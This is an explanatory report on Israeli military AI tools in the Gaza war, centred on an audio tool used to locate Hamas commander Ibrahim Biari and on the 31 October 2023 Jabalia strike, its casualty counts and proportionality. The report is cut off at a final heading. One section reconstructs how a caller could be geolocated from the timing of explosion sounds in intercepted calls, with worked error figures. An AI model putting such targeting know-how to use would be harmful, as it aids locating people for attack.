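# Israel's AI Tools in the Gaza War and the Strike on Ibrahim Biari

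## The New York Times report and the people who built the tools

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli military intelligence built or upgraded, and used, several artificial-intelligence tools. Much of what the public knows about the tools' makers comes from a New York Times report of 25 April 2025, *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025). It describes an audio tool that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, used to estimate where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was making phone calls. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023, killing Biari and at least 126 civilians by the count of Airwars, a London-based monitor. The report also covers facial recognition, an Arabic language model and Lavender, a machine-learning system that rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

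The audio tool helped Israel locate a man it already wanted to kill. Facial recognition and Lavender helped to identify people whose names or allegiances the military did not know. Commanders decided separately whether to attack.

### The sources behind each claim

Frenkel and Odenheimer interviewed nine American and Israeli defence officials, who spoke anonymously because the work is confidential. All nine support the report's broadest claim, but its more specific claims come from fewer of them.

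| Claim | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|
| Israel tested and fielded AI-backed tools in this war to a degree not seen before | Nine American and Israeli defence officials |
| Unit 8200 added AI to an older audio tool and used it to find Biari | Three Israeli and American officials briefed on the events |
| AI tools quickly received clearance for use after 7 October | Four Israeli officials |
| Soldiers and reservists from technology companies developed many of the tools together | Three people with knowledge of the technologies |
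| The military used AI for facial recognition, lists of possible targets and an Arabic chatbot | Two people with knowledge of the programmes |
| Engineers later refined the audio tool, which intelligence officers used to look for hostages | Two Israeli officers |

Three sources is a respectable number for a secret programme, but the groups of sources may overlap, and an official "briefed on the events" may not have operated the audio tool or seen its output. The New York Times also reported that the technologies had sometimes led to mistaken identifications, arrests and civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the article the same day, attributed the claim about deaths to three officials.

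Much of the list was already public. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) had traced the Gospel, a system that generates targets, to Unit 8200 through posts on the Israeli military's website. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, described how the Gospel refilled the military's target bank with hundreds more targets. The Times itself had reported on the facial recognition programme in March 2024. Its sources were three security officials who spoke up because they thought the programme misused time and resources, according to The Jerusalem Post.

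The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024. Seven weeks before the Times report, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* disclosed the Arabic model and the recruitment of reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Frenkel and Odenheimer mainly added reporting on the audio tool, its part in the Biari strike, and the hub where soldiers and reservists worked together. The claim about the audio tool is the newest of these and has the least outside support.

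### Unit 8200 and the Studio

Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took more than 250 hostages. Israel set out to eradicate Hamas in response. Biari, who commanded the group's Jabaliya battalion in northern Gaza, was an early target. According to *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, he had played a significant role in organising the attack and then led the fighting in the north. Ynet also linked him to two decades of rocket fire and to the 2004 attack on the port of Ashdod, which killed ten Israelis. Israeli intelligence officers believed he was hiding in the tunnels under Gaza. They could intercept his calls but could not tell where he was.

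The task of solving that problem went to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate and is roughly the counterpart of the US National Security Agency. The unit had turned towards AI long before the war. Misbar (2025), summarising the Washington Post investigation, reported that commanders including Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, reorganised it around engineers. In the years before the unit built a chatbot for spoken Arabic, they cut Arabic-language specialists, removed leaders who resisted AI and disbanded groups that did not work on data-mining. One source told the Post that by 7 October engineering and technology staff made up 60 per cent of the unit, double the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders thought this focus on AI had contributed significantly to Israel's failure that day.

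Four Israeli officials told the Times that AI technologies quickly received clearance for deployment after the Hamas attack. The unit had developed the audio tool, for example, about ten years earlier but had never used it in battle. The hunt for Biari gave engineers a reason to add AI to it. The strike came 24 days after the Hamas attack, so the upgrade and the first operational use both happened within that time. Frenkel and Odenheimer do not describe any trial of the upgraded tool before that first use.

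Much of the other work took place at an innovation hub known as the Studio, which Unit 8200 set up to match experts with AI projects. Enlisted soldiers from the unit worked there with reservists who had civilian jobs at technology companies. Three Israeli officers attributed the Arabic model to the Studio. The reporters credited the audio upgrade to engineers in Unit 8200 without specifying whether reservists took part, and they gave no figures for the Studio's staff or budget.

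### Reservists from Google, Microsoft and Meta

The history of that model shows why the unit wanted outsiders. In a 2024 conference lecture that +972 Magazine drew on, Israeli intelligence officer Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff said he led the work and described how it began. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army formed a team to adapt such technology for military use. The team got stuck because OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit build it into an internal, offline system. The models then available could also process only formal Arabic, not the spoken dialects used in intercepted calls.

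The mobilisation of October 2023 brought in people who had built language models professionally. One security source told +972 that they had knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide." Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli firm AI21 Labs, confirmed on the record that some of the firm's employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Goshen explained that a security agency cannot rely on a service like ChatGPT and has to run AI on a system cut off from other networks. This evidence suggests that the reservists mainly contributed their knowledge of how to train and run a large model in-house when nobody would supply one ready-made.

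Avi Hasson, who runs Startup Nation Central, an Israeli non-profit that connects investors with companies, made a broader claim to the Times. Hasson credited reservists from Meta, Google and Microsoft with driving innovation in drones and in data integration (combining separate stores of information), and said they brought know-how and access to important technologies that the military lacked. Hasson did not specify whether "access" meant familiarity with methods or use of something a company owned.

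Google told the Times that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that their work as reservists is not connected to the company. It had given +972 nearly the same answer a month earlier. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to both outlets. Google's reply is reasonable on the question of who was responsible for the work, since Israel calls up reservists as individuals and neither investigation produced evidence that an employer sent them or handed over its code. But engineers still used expertise they had acquired at these companies to build military tools, whether or not the companies had any say.

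### Cloud and AI services sold to the military

An engineer leaving for reserve duty does not mean that the employer has sold anything to the Israeli military. But several of the same companies also do business with the military directly, and the evidence for that includes company records as well as interviews.

In early 2025, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed that the army was buying OpenAI's language model through Microsoft's cloud. In February, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report based on internal company data, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the October 7 attack. That figure has no published starting level, and it measures how much AI the military used, a large part of it for transcription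 and translation, rather than the number of targets. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes. Google and Amazon also supply cloud computing and AI under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and search material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and texts. An analyst could find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or a passage in which one person gave another directions, and then check it against the military's in-house AI systems to pinpoint a location. The audio tool worked from the background sounds of a call rather than its words.

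It could also introduce errors. One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew, although the military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. Analysts combine AI with so many other kinds of intelligence that its part in an error is extremely hard to isolate, according to sources in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025), a fuller version of the investigation. The military told the AP that AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy," and had often reduced civilian casualties.

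OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. The military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, which gave it something close to what OpenAI had earlier refused Unit 8200. Between the refusal and the purchase, OpenAI had replaced its ban on military use with terms that allow some national-security work.

In August 2025, Abraham (2025) reported with The Guardian, in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto a segregated area of Azure. The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between Sariel and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Israeli sources said it aimed to store "a million calls an hour." The reporters had 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked company documents. The documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes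 of Israeli military data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio, were on servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, but the reporters could not establish how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, though it is not publicly known whether the archive ever held Biari's calls.

Microsoft's account changed as these reports appeared. In May 2025, the company said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the defence ministry does on clouds run by other firms. It also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government limited emergency help after 7 October, intended for rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing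 others.

The August report led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off specified cloud and AI subscriptions of one unit in the ministry, which Smith did not name but The Guardian identified as Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records and did not open the customer's files. Those records could show storage and spending, but not whether a given recording had led to a given strike.

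The inquiry closed on 4 June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the factual findings unchanged and promised stricter vetting of national-security contracts, periodic checks on how customers use sensitive services, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World said in *EVIDENCE AT RISK* that the September decision was reportedly complicating a US prosecution over the 7 October attack. The defendant in that case is contesting the authentication of six recordings.

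One measure in the June summary covers employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and the reason for it is the company's Israeli office. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still its reservists. The inquiry had examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli business, had left the month before amid ethics violations in dealings with Israeli security bodies, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. Reserve duty and commercial sales are separate ties to the military, and different people are responsible for each, but at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary the same person could have both. This makes it harder to rely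 on a blanket statement that reserve work has no connection to an employer.

### Drone makers and the case for human decisions

Weapons firms have a more straightforward relationship with the military, because they sell products for military use. The Times cited XTEND, a software and drone company whose main clients are the Israeli military and the US Department of Defense. Aviv Shapira, its founder and chief executive, described AI algorithms that let a drone lock on to a target and follow it from a distance. Older homing systems steered towards a stored image of the target. The newer software recognises the object itself, such as a car or a person, and tracks it as it moves, but only after someone has picked the target. Shapira, speaking about his own customers, said that both understood the ethical implications and discussed responsible use.

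Hadas Lorber heads an institute for responsible AI at the Holon Institute of Technology and was a senior director at Israel's National Security Council. Lorber told the Times that the urgency of the crisis had sped up innovation and produced advantages that proved critical in combat. Lorber also said the technologies raised "serious ethical questions" and called for checks and balances, with humans making the final decisions.

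Israeli security officials told Elisha Ben Kimon (2026), writing in Ynet's Hebrew edition, that at least two people handle a target before an attack, even with the most advanced systems. The Biari strike would meet that standard because commanders ordered it, but they had only an approximate location for him.

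## How the audio tool estimated Biari's location

The upgraded audio tool analysed the background noise in Biari's intercepted phone calls to identify an approximate area from which he was probably calling. The sounds it analysed included sonic booms and airstrikes, according to Ynet.

Reports differ on how precisely the tool located Biari. The Times wrote that it gave an approximate location. Ynet's summary of that report first says Israel used the tool to "pinpoint" Biari, then later says it found the "likely location" of his calls. The less precise wording is safer because it matches the Times report and fits what other intelligence sources had already told +972 Magazine about the strike.

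Israel's military did not mention AI at the time. In a statement on 31 October 2023, the IDF (2023) said its jets had killed Biari "acting on ISA intelligence." The ISA is the Israel Security Agency, or Shin Bet, which is separate from Unit 8200. The two accounts are compatible. According to +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a February 2025 investigation by Yuval Abraham, the Shin Bet often directed strikes on senior Hamas leaders, and it could have drawn on Unit 8200's intercepts. But the statement does not confirm the audio tool's role, and the evidence for that is still the accounts of the three officials who spoke to the Times.

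### How background noise could place a caller

The method is secret, so any account of how it works is a reconstruction. The simplest reconstruction starts from the fact that an air force knows roughly where and when its own bombs explode.

If a bomb explodes at a known place and time, a caller at distance *d* hears it *d*/*c* seconds later, where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second in air at 20°C. An analyst who finds the bang in the recording can calculate *d* from the delay, and the caller must be somewhere on a circle of that radius around the explosion.

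The phone network complicates this because it adds a delay before the sound reaches whoever is recording the call. *One-way transmission time* (2003), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, recommends that network planners keep the one-way delay under 400 milliseconds. Sound travels 137 metres in that time, so ignoring the delay could misplace the circle by that much.

Comparing two explosions removes the problem. Say that two bombs explode 10 seconds apart and the bangs are 11 seconds apart in the recording. The second bomb was then 343 metres farther from the caller than the first, whatever the network added, provided it added the same amount both times. In symbols, with *t* for the time of each explosion and *T* for its time in the recording:

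*T*₂ − *T*₁ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/*c*

All the points that satisfy this equation lie on one branch of a hyperbola. A third explosion gives another hyperbola, and the caller is where the curves cross. The curves can cross twice, so a fourth explosion helps rule out the false position. More explosions also average out some of the timing error. Ships and aircraft once navigated in much the same way, using radio pulses from pairs of stations.

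The estimate is more precise when the explosions surround the caller, because the curves then cross at wide angles. If the explosions all lie in one direction, the curves run almost parallel and a small timing error moves the crossing point a long way. A sonic boom could also be used, but the calculation is harder because the shock wave sweeps across the ground behind a moving aircraft, and the analyst needs to know its flight path.

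Engineers who use shared sounds to locate microphones often have a harder problem because they do not know where the sounds came from either. *Self-Localization of Distributed Microphone Arrays Using One Source and Acoustic Reflections* (2026) cites a theoretical minimum of 12 sounds for five microphones, or six sounds for ten microphones. Three earlier methods used between 10 and 20 sounds, since small errors in arrival times can badly distort the result. Israel would have had only one microphone, Biari's phone. Its own bombing records would have supplied most of the missing information, but the estimate would still have been sensitive to timing errors.

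Phone recordings from Gaza can hold this kind of detail. Bellingcat's *What Audio Analysis Reveals About Aid Workers Killed in Gaza* (2025) used a video from a dead medic's phone to estimate that the first shots came from about 40 to 45 metres away. In an analysis published by the research group Forensic Architecture, the audio investigators Earshot studied an emergency call made from a car in Gaza City in January 2024. They counted 64 gunshots in six seconds and used intervals of 24 to 40 milliseconds in the sound to place the tank that fired them 13 to 23 metres from the car. Both analyses estimated the distance to a nearby gun, which is much easier than locating a hidden phone from explosions a kilometre or more away.

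Another possible method is to trace internet calls to a particular room from its acoustics, as Nagaraja and Shah (2020) proposed in *VoipLoc*. They noted that internet addresses and phone masts place a caller only within a large area. They also advised against relying on background sounds, because the source may be absent when it is needed. That objection is weaker in a place under heavy bombardment. The sounds Ynet lists suggest that outside noise was central to the Israeli tool, but they do not show how the tool used it.

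### A worked example

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a caller who hears an explosion 5 seconds after it happens is about 1,715 metres away from it. An error of 0.3 seconds in that delay changes the estimated distance by about 100 metres. If the error could go either way and there is only one explosion to measure from, the caller could be anywhere in a ring about 200 metres wide and 1,715 metres in radius. That ring covers about 2.2 square kilometres, which is larger than the entire Jabalia refugee camp, where the strike took place (1.4 square kilometres).

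Several explosions could shrink the ring to a patch. If that patch were a circle with a radius of 100 metres, it would cover 3.1 hectares. The camp's density before the war gives an estimate of how many people might live there. Dawn reported after the strike that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, put the camp's registered refugees at about 116,000; The New Arab gives the exact figure as 116,011. That is about 83,000 people per square kilometre, or 2,600 in the circle.

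Not all registered refugees live in the camp, however. A 2017 figure for the camp's population is 49,462, which lowers the estimated number of people in the circle to about 1,100.

| Radius of the area | Equivalent timing error | Area | People, using the 2017 population | People, using registered refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.15 s | 0.8 ha | 280 | 650 |
| 100 m | 0.3 s | 3.1 ha | 1,100 | 2,600 |
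| 200 m | 0.6 s | 12.6 ha | 4,400 | 10,400 |

Doubling the radius quadruples the number of people, so the tool's margin of error matters a great deal in a place this crowded. Neither column gives the number present on 31 October. Israel had ordered civilians to leave northern Gaza on 13 October, though Al-Monitor (2023) reported that large numbers were believed to remain. Displaced families had also moved into the camp's UN schools. Both columns estimate how many people lived in the area where Biari could have been, not how many a strike there would kill.

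The 0.3-second figure is only an illustration. A sharp bang timed to within 0.03 seconds would give an error of about 10 metres in open air. Wind makes that accuracy hard to achieve at long range. A steady wind of 5 metres per second along the sound's path would shift the 1,715-metre estimate by about 25 metres.

### Where AI could help, and why tunnels are difficult

The geometry needs no AI. The difficult part is finding a faint explosion under speech and static, and deciding which explosion it was.

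Machine learning is good at the first of these tasks. In *Explosion Detection Using Smartphones*, Takazawa, Popenhagen and colleagues (2024) trained two models on 326 smartphone recordings of 70 explosions, made between 430 metres and 23 kilometres away, and on 2,000 everyday sounds. The combined system labelled a sound as an explosion only when both models agreed. This reduced false alarms, such as when the low-frequency model alone mistook a recording of a dog for a blast. The combined system recognised more than 96 per cent of the explosions in its test set.

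Those phones recorded directly, though, and a phone call preserves less of the sound. A one-ton TNT explosion is strongest at around 6 hertz and a one-kilogram explosion at around 63, while a traditional phone line cuts off most sound below about 300 hertz. One of the two models excluded everything below 125 hertz, and it misclassified an explosion 11 kilometres away as ambient noise. An intercepted call could lose the same low frequencies.

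Noise is another problem, and arms companies already work on it. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025) describes military gunshot detectors that miss shots, raise false alarms and misplace the shooter when engine noise interferes. It proposes using a neural network to clean up the signal. The AI that Unit 8200 added may have done something similar.

Matching each sound to the right explosion is more error-prone than detecting the sound. During heavy bombing, several explosions may fit the same sound. If the software picks one that happened two seconds before or after the right one, the distance is wrong by nearly 700 metres. The resulting position can look precise but be wrong. Checking it against more explosions would help, if the call lasted long enough to include them.

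Tunnels can also distort the distance estimate. Estimates put most of Gaza's tunnels 20 to 30 metres underground, where earth muffles sound and changes its route. If the sound of an explosion enters through a shaft and travels an extra 200 metres to the caller, it arrives about 0.6 seconds late, making the caller seem farther away than he is. Sound also travels faster through many kinds of ground than through air. At 1,500 metres per second, it would cover 1,715 metres in just over a second, and an analyst who assumed it came through air would put the caller less than 400 metres from the explosion. The public accounts do not specify what kind of phone Biari used, or whether he called from deep in a tunnel or near an entrance, where he would have been much easier to locate.

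### Locating a known person and searching for hostages

Israel knew Biari's name and rank before it used the audio tool. Confirming that a voice on a call was his would be a separate task, called speaker recognition. Documents described by The Intercept (2018) show that the US National Security Agency had used speaker recognition to link people to their earlier calls even when they changed phone numbers, and to verify a recording of Saddam Hussein. None of the reporting on Biari describes such a check. Even a perfect voice match would not have narrowed the area where he might have been.

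Lavender, by contrast, predicted which residents belonged to an armed group, so its errors could lead the military to attack someone who was never a fighter. An error in the audio tool's estimate could lead the military to attack the wrong building even if it had identified the right man. Even when the tool gets the general area right, hundreds of other people may be there.

Israeli intelligence later used the tool to search for hostages, together with maps and images of the tunnel network. The maps could have narrowed the search considerably. If a single known tunnel runs through the middle of a circle with a 100-metre radius, an analyst has to search about 200 metres of passage instead of three hectares. Hostages can seldom make phone calls, so the tool presumably located their guards.

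Ynet says the engineers later refined the tool for "more accurate identification of individuals," while The Jerusalem Post says they refined it to find hostages. The Jerusalem Post's account fits better with everything else known about the tool, which worked out where a call came from.

No published account names a hostage the tool helped find. On 10 November 2023, ten days after the Biari strike, Israel bombed a tunnel to kill the Hamas brigade commander Ahmed Ghandour and also killed three hostages. The military said it had no indication they were there. Three security sources told +972 Magazine that there had been ambiguous intelligence about hostages nearby. It is not known whether anyone used the audio tool in that case.

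Outsiders cannot check the claim that the tool was refined, or tell how much it improved. Israel has not published the tool's error radius before or after the changes, any test results, how many times the military used it, or how often it gave a false location.

### Bombing wide areas above tunnels

Abraham interviewed 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet who had worked on strikes against tunnels. They said the military often had only a "polygon," an area thought to contain the target. One put the radius of attacks on these areas at "tens and sometimes hundreds of meters." The sources described the Biari strike as this kind of "broad-area attack." Their account supports the claim that Biari's position was uncertain. It appeared 11 weeks before the Times report and does not mention the audio tool, so it does not confirm how Israel estimated his position.

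An Air Force source explained the method, which the military calls "tiling." Planners cover the polygon with bunker-buster bombs, spaced by the bomb's blast radius of a few metres. The number of bombs needed quickly becomes impractical. If each bomb covers a square 10 metres across, a circle with a 100-metre radius needs more than 300. The source said that crews sometimes covered only half the area, preferring a 50 per cent chance of success to none. In one case, planners considered using 80 bombs against a commander but used 10, and he survived.

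Bombs did not have to land on the target, however. The sources said the military also aimed to collapse tunnels around him, or to kill him with carbon monoxide that the explosions released underground, which could be lethal hundreds of metres away. Guy Hazoot, a reserve brigadier general and the only source to give his name, said the military had discovered this effect by accident in 2017.

Wide-area bombing could still miss its target, as it did in two failed strikes on Mohammed Shabana, the commander of Hamas's Rafah brigade. A source said the first failed because an underdeveloped technological capability left the polygon "off," and the second because of a shortage of bombs. The source did not name the capability, so there is no good reason to assume it was the audio tool.

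The military called the allegation about gas "baseless," along with claims that it had approved an attack expected to kill hundreds of civilians or had bombed "entire neighborhoods." In the reply published by +972 Magazine, the military did not address how precisely it knew where its targets were.

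## The strike of 31 October 2023 and how it was approved

After the audio tool gave an approximate area for Biari, commanders had to decide whether to bomb it. Officers were reportedly warned that the area was densely populated and that the air force would have to hit several buildings to be sure of killing him. They approved the strike, but Israel has not published their names or the number of civilian deaths they expected.

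An Israeli military official described the usual procedure in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target. Operational planners choose the weapon and the timing. Military lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Staff check the area again just before the strike, and a separate unit assesses the results. The audio tool's estimate would have been part of the intelligence gathered at the start. The official was answering criticism of a film and did not discuss Biari, so this account describes how the process is meant to work, not what happened on 31 October.

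By 1 November, the 26th day of the war, the military had struck more than 11,000 targets, according to the IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023). That is an average of over 400 a day. Officers probably spent longer on a senior commander than on a typical target, but how much longer is unknown.

Hours after the strike, CNN's Wolf Blitzer pressed the military spokesman Richard Hecht on whether Israel had bombed the camp knowing civilians were there. Hecht denied that Israel had gone ahead knowing it would kill innocent people. Asked again about the refugees in the camp, he called it "the tragedy of war" and said Israel had been telling civilians for days to move south. Airwars, which published the transcript, treats this as an acknowledgement that the military knew civilians were present.

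### Bombs and craters

Bellingcat used a Reuters live stream to time the strike at about 2:24 in the afternoon. Airwars' *ISPT0783* (2023), the fullest public record of the strike's effects, draws together news reports, expert opinions and posts by relatives. The Guardian counted at least five craters, the largest about 12 metres across. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon munitions expert, thought a GBU-31 best fitted the largest crater. Chris Cobb-Smith, a former UN weapons inspector, thought the weapon was either a GBU-31 or a bunker-busting GBU-56. Both bombs weigh about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms).

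Israel did not confirm the type or number of bombs, or which craters came from collapsing tunnels. The identification of the bombs is therefore only probable, though the two experts agreed on the weight and on the guidance system, a kit known as a JDAM that steers a bomb to set coordinates. A bomb with this kit can land within metres of those coordinates, but that precision helps little when planners know only roughly where the target is.

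Garlasco said that bombs like these, when fitted with a delayed fuse to destroy tunnels, burrow into the ground before exploding. The explosion shakes the earth like a small earthquake and can make the buildings above collapse. A spokesman for Gaza's civil defence service said the bombing had destroyed 20 buildings. Abdel Kareem Rayyan, a resident who lost 15 relatives, gave Reuters the same number.

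### Counting the dead

Airwars built its count mainly from names. Its researchers collected posts in which relatives and friends announced deaths, compared them to avoid counting anyone twice, and identified at least 116 civilians. According to Common Dreams, the group said it had never recorded so many named victims in a single event. Airwars then added people whom sources mentioned but did not name. If a post said that a man had died with "his whole family" without giving details, Airwars counted two deaths. It did the same for an unspecified number of "children." These additions brought the minimum to 126.

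Airwars has since raised that figure to at least 149 civilians killed. The new figure appears in the Jabalia entry of *The Killings They Tweeted*, Airwars' collection of strikes whose footage the Israeli military had posted.

| Version of the Airwars count | Civilians killed | Children among them | Combatants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment as revised in December 2024 | At least 126 | 68 | 12–24 |
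| Summary as updated in March 2025 | 126–143 | 68 or 69 | 12–24 |
| Current summary | 149–156 | 85 | 3–24 |

All three versions give 280 injured, a number from the director of the nearby Indonesian Hospital. The director told the BBC that the hospital had received 400 casualties, 120 of them dead, which leaves 280 injured.

Some of the method's weaknesses would make the count too high. In December 2024 a social media user pointed out that Airwars had classed two adults as children. Airwars corrected both, and when it checked the family against health ministry lists, it found two nine-year-olds it had classed as adults. Critics also argued that 21 members of the same family had died in a second strike on the site the next day. Airwars kept them in the count because people had named them online on 31 October, which is a good reason if the posts are correctly dated. One man on the list appears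 in a video in combat gear and may have been a militant. Airwars (2023) had matched only four of its 112 listed names to health ministry identity records by March 2025.

Other choices lower the count. Counting a whole family as two people will usually be too low, and Airwars left out 120 people whom Hamas officials had reported missing by 2 November. The minimum looks conservative overall, though the exact number is uncertain.

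The number of militants is much harder to establish. The military's first statement said that "a large number of terrorists" had died with Biari. The next morning its chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said in a briefing published by the IDF (2023) that dozens had been around him in the same area. Israel did not publish a list of names. Airwars reached its range of 12 to 24 by converting phrases such as "dozens" into numbers, so the range does not independently confirm Israel's claim. Airwars now gives a minimum of three.

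Hamas denied that any of its leaders had been in the camp and accused Israel of trying to justify a crime. Its armed wing said the bombing had also killed seven civilian hostages, three of them with foreign passports. It did not name them. Airwars found no corroboration and included the seven only in its upper estimate.

Hecht told CNN that he could not confirm Biari's death, then said in the same answer that "we know that he was killed." The military announced the death as fact that day, and the Israeli and American officials who described the audio tool to the New York Times in 2025 still regarded him as dead. His death is therefore likely, but the confirmation comes from Israel and its main ally. Hamas's denial is not strong evidence either, since the group had an obvious reason to deny that a commander was hiding among refugees.

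### Whether planners could have foreseen the collapse

Israeli spokesmen blamed much of the destruction on the tunnels. Hagari said the strike had brought down the buildings of a Hamas compound and the tunnels underneath, and that the collapse of the tunnels had brought down more buildings. Jonathan Conricus, another spokesman, said the main strike had landed between buildings and the apartment buildings had fallen only because the underground complex was destroyed. He told reporters, "We don't intend for the ground to collapse."

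Tunnels probably caused some of the damage, but Conricus's claim that they were the only cause is doubtful. Garlasco noted that the blast wave also brings buildings down, and Hagari said the compound collapsed from the strike itself.

Planners have to count the harm they can foresee, even if they don't intend it, so intent matters less here than it seems to. The planners of this strike believed Biari was in tunnels under a crowded camp, and the bombs they probably used can break tunnels by shaking the ground. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that bombing wide areas in this way brought down several apartment buildings on the people inside, without warning. The officers had also heard beforehand that several buildings would have to be hit.

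Two weeks earlier, on 17 October, Israel had bombed the Bureij refugee camp to kill another Hamas commander, Ayman Nofal. Airwars counted at least 92 civilian deaths there. Tunnels may have had nothing to do with those deaths, but the strike had already shown how many people an attack on one commander in a crowded camp could kill.

Planners may not have been able to predict which buildings would fall, because that would have required a good map of the tunnels. Without one, it is sensible to allow for more collapses, since leaving them out means assuming that the ground will hold. Israel's officers had already seen what could happen when Israel bombed the same place again the next day.

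### The proportionality argument

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm commanders expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The final death toll is evidence of what they should have expected, but it does not by itself determine whether the strike was lawful. A lawful strike can kill far more people than anyone reasonably foresaw, and a strike expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody dies.

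The argument for the strike rests on Biari's military value. Hagari said that the attacks on Kibbutz Erez and Netiv HaAsara on 7 October had come from Biari's command (The Washington Times, 2023). Those attacks could justify putting him on trial, but they count towards military advantage only as evidence of what he might do next. His role at the time of the strike matters more. According to the IDF, he had overseen all Hamas military operations in northern Gaza since Israeli ground forces entered, and the strike was part of a wider attack on his battalion. Killing him could have disrupted the defence Israeli soldiers were facing that week.

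Any fighters with Biari would add to the military advantage only if planners knew about them before the strike, and the public claims about dozens of militants all came afterwards. His death did not end the fighting nearby. Hagari described significant battles in northern Gaza that night, including one at a multi-storey building in the Jabaliya area.

The largest gap in the evidence is the expected civilian harm, because Israel has not released an estimate for the Biari strike. One very probably existed. In Ynet's *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, an Israeli officer said planners estimate how many people a JDAM would kill if it went off course, and that this goes "up the chain for senior approval." The warning about density and the need to hit several buildings suggest that the estimate for Biari should have been high, especially for a strike in mid-afternoon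 without a specific warning to residents.

Commanders must also take feasible precautions, a duty separate from proportionality. Airwars found no reports of a warning before this strike. A warning would probably have reached Biari too, and he might have left through the tunnels, so the military had a real reason not to give one. The general order to move south does not remove the duty, because civilians who stay behind are still protected as civilians. The military accepts this, and said in October 2026 that its directives do not allow forces to disregard people who remain after an evacuation warning.

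Israel could also have waited for a more precise location or used smaller bombs. A reserve colonel and fighter pilot identified as A. told Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, that crews can delay an attack, change the size of the bomb, or first use a "roof knock" to get people out. However, smaller bombs might not have reached a deep tunnel, and a roof knock has the same drawback as any other warning. Waiting was the most serious alternative, but Biari might have moved or stopped making calls while he went on directing the fighting. Whether that risk justified bombing a neighbourhood at once depends on how often Israel could expect to locate him again, which the military has not addressed publicly.

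The remaining question is whether the civilian harm was excessive, and the law gives no formula for deciding that. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* correctly points out that the law does not require fewer dead civilians than combatants. On the current Airwars figures, at least 149 civilians died alongside 3 to 24 combatants, or between 6 and 50 civilians for each combatant. No court could convict a commander on that ratio alone, but the rule, which the newspaper calls "highly elastic," must still prohibit some attacks.

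If planners expected 100 or more civilian deaths, there is a strong case that the harm was excessive, because the gain was one battalion commander, whose location was uncertain, and an unverified number of fighters. If they expected 20 or 30, the approval is easier to defend, and the failure was an estimate that was too low by a factor of five or more.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights expressed concern soon afterwards that the attacks on the camp might be "disproportionate attacks that could amount to war crimes." In June 2024, the UN human rights office included Jabaliya in a study of six Israeli strikes. A criminal conviction would require more than a breach of the proportionality rule. Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the harm must be clearly excessive, and the person who ordered the attack must have known it would be.

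### How many civilian deaths commanders could approve

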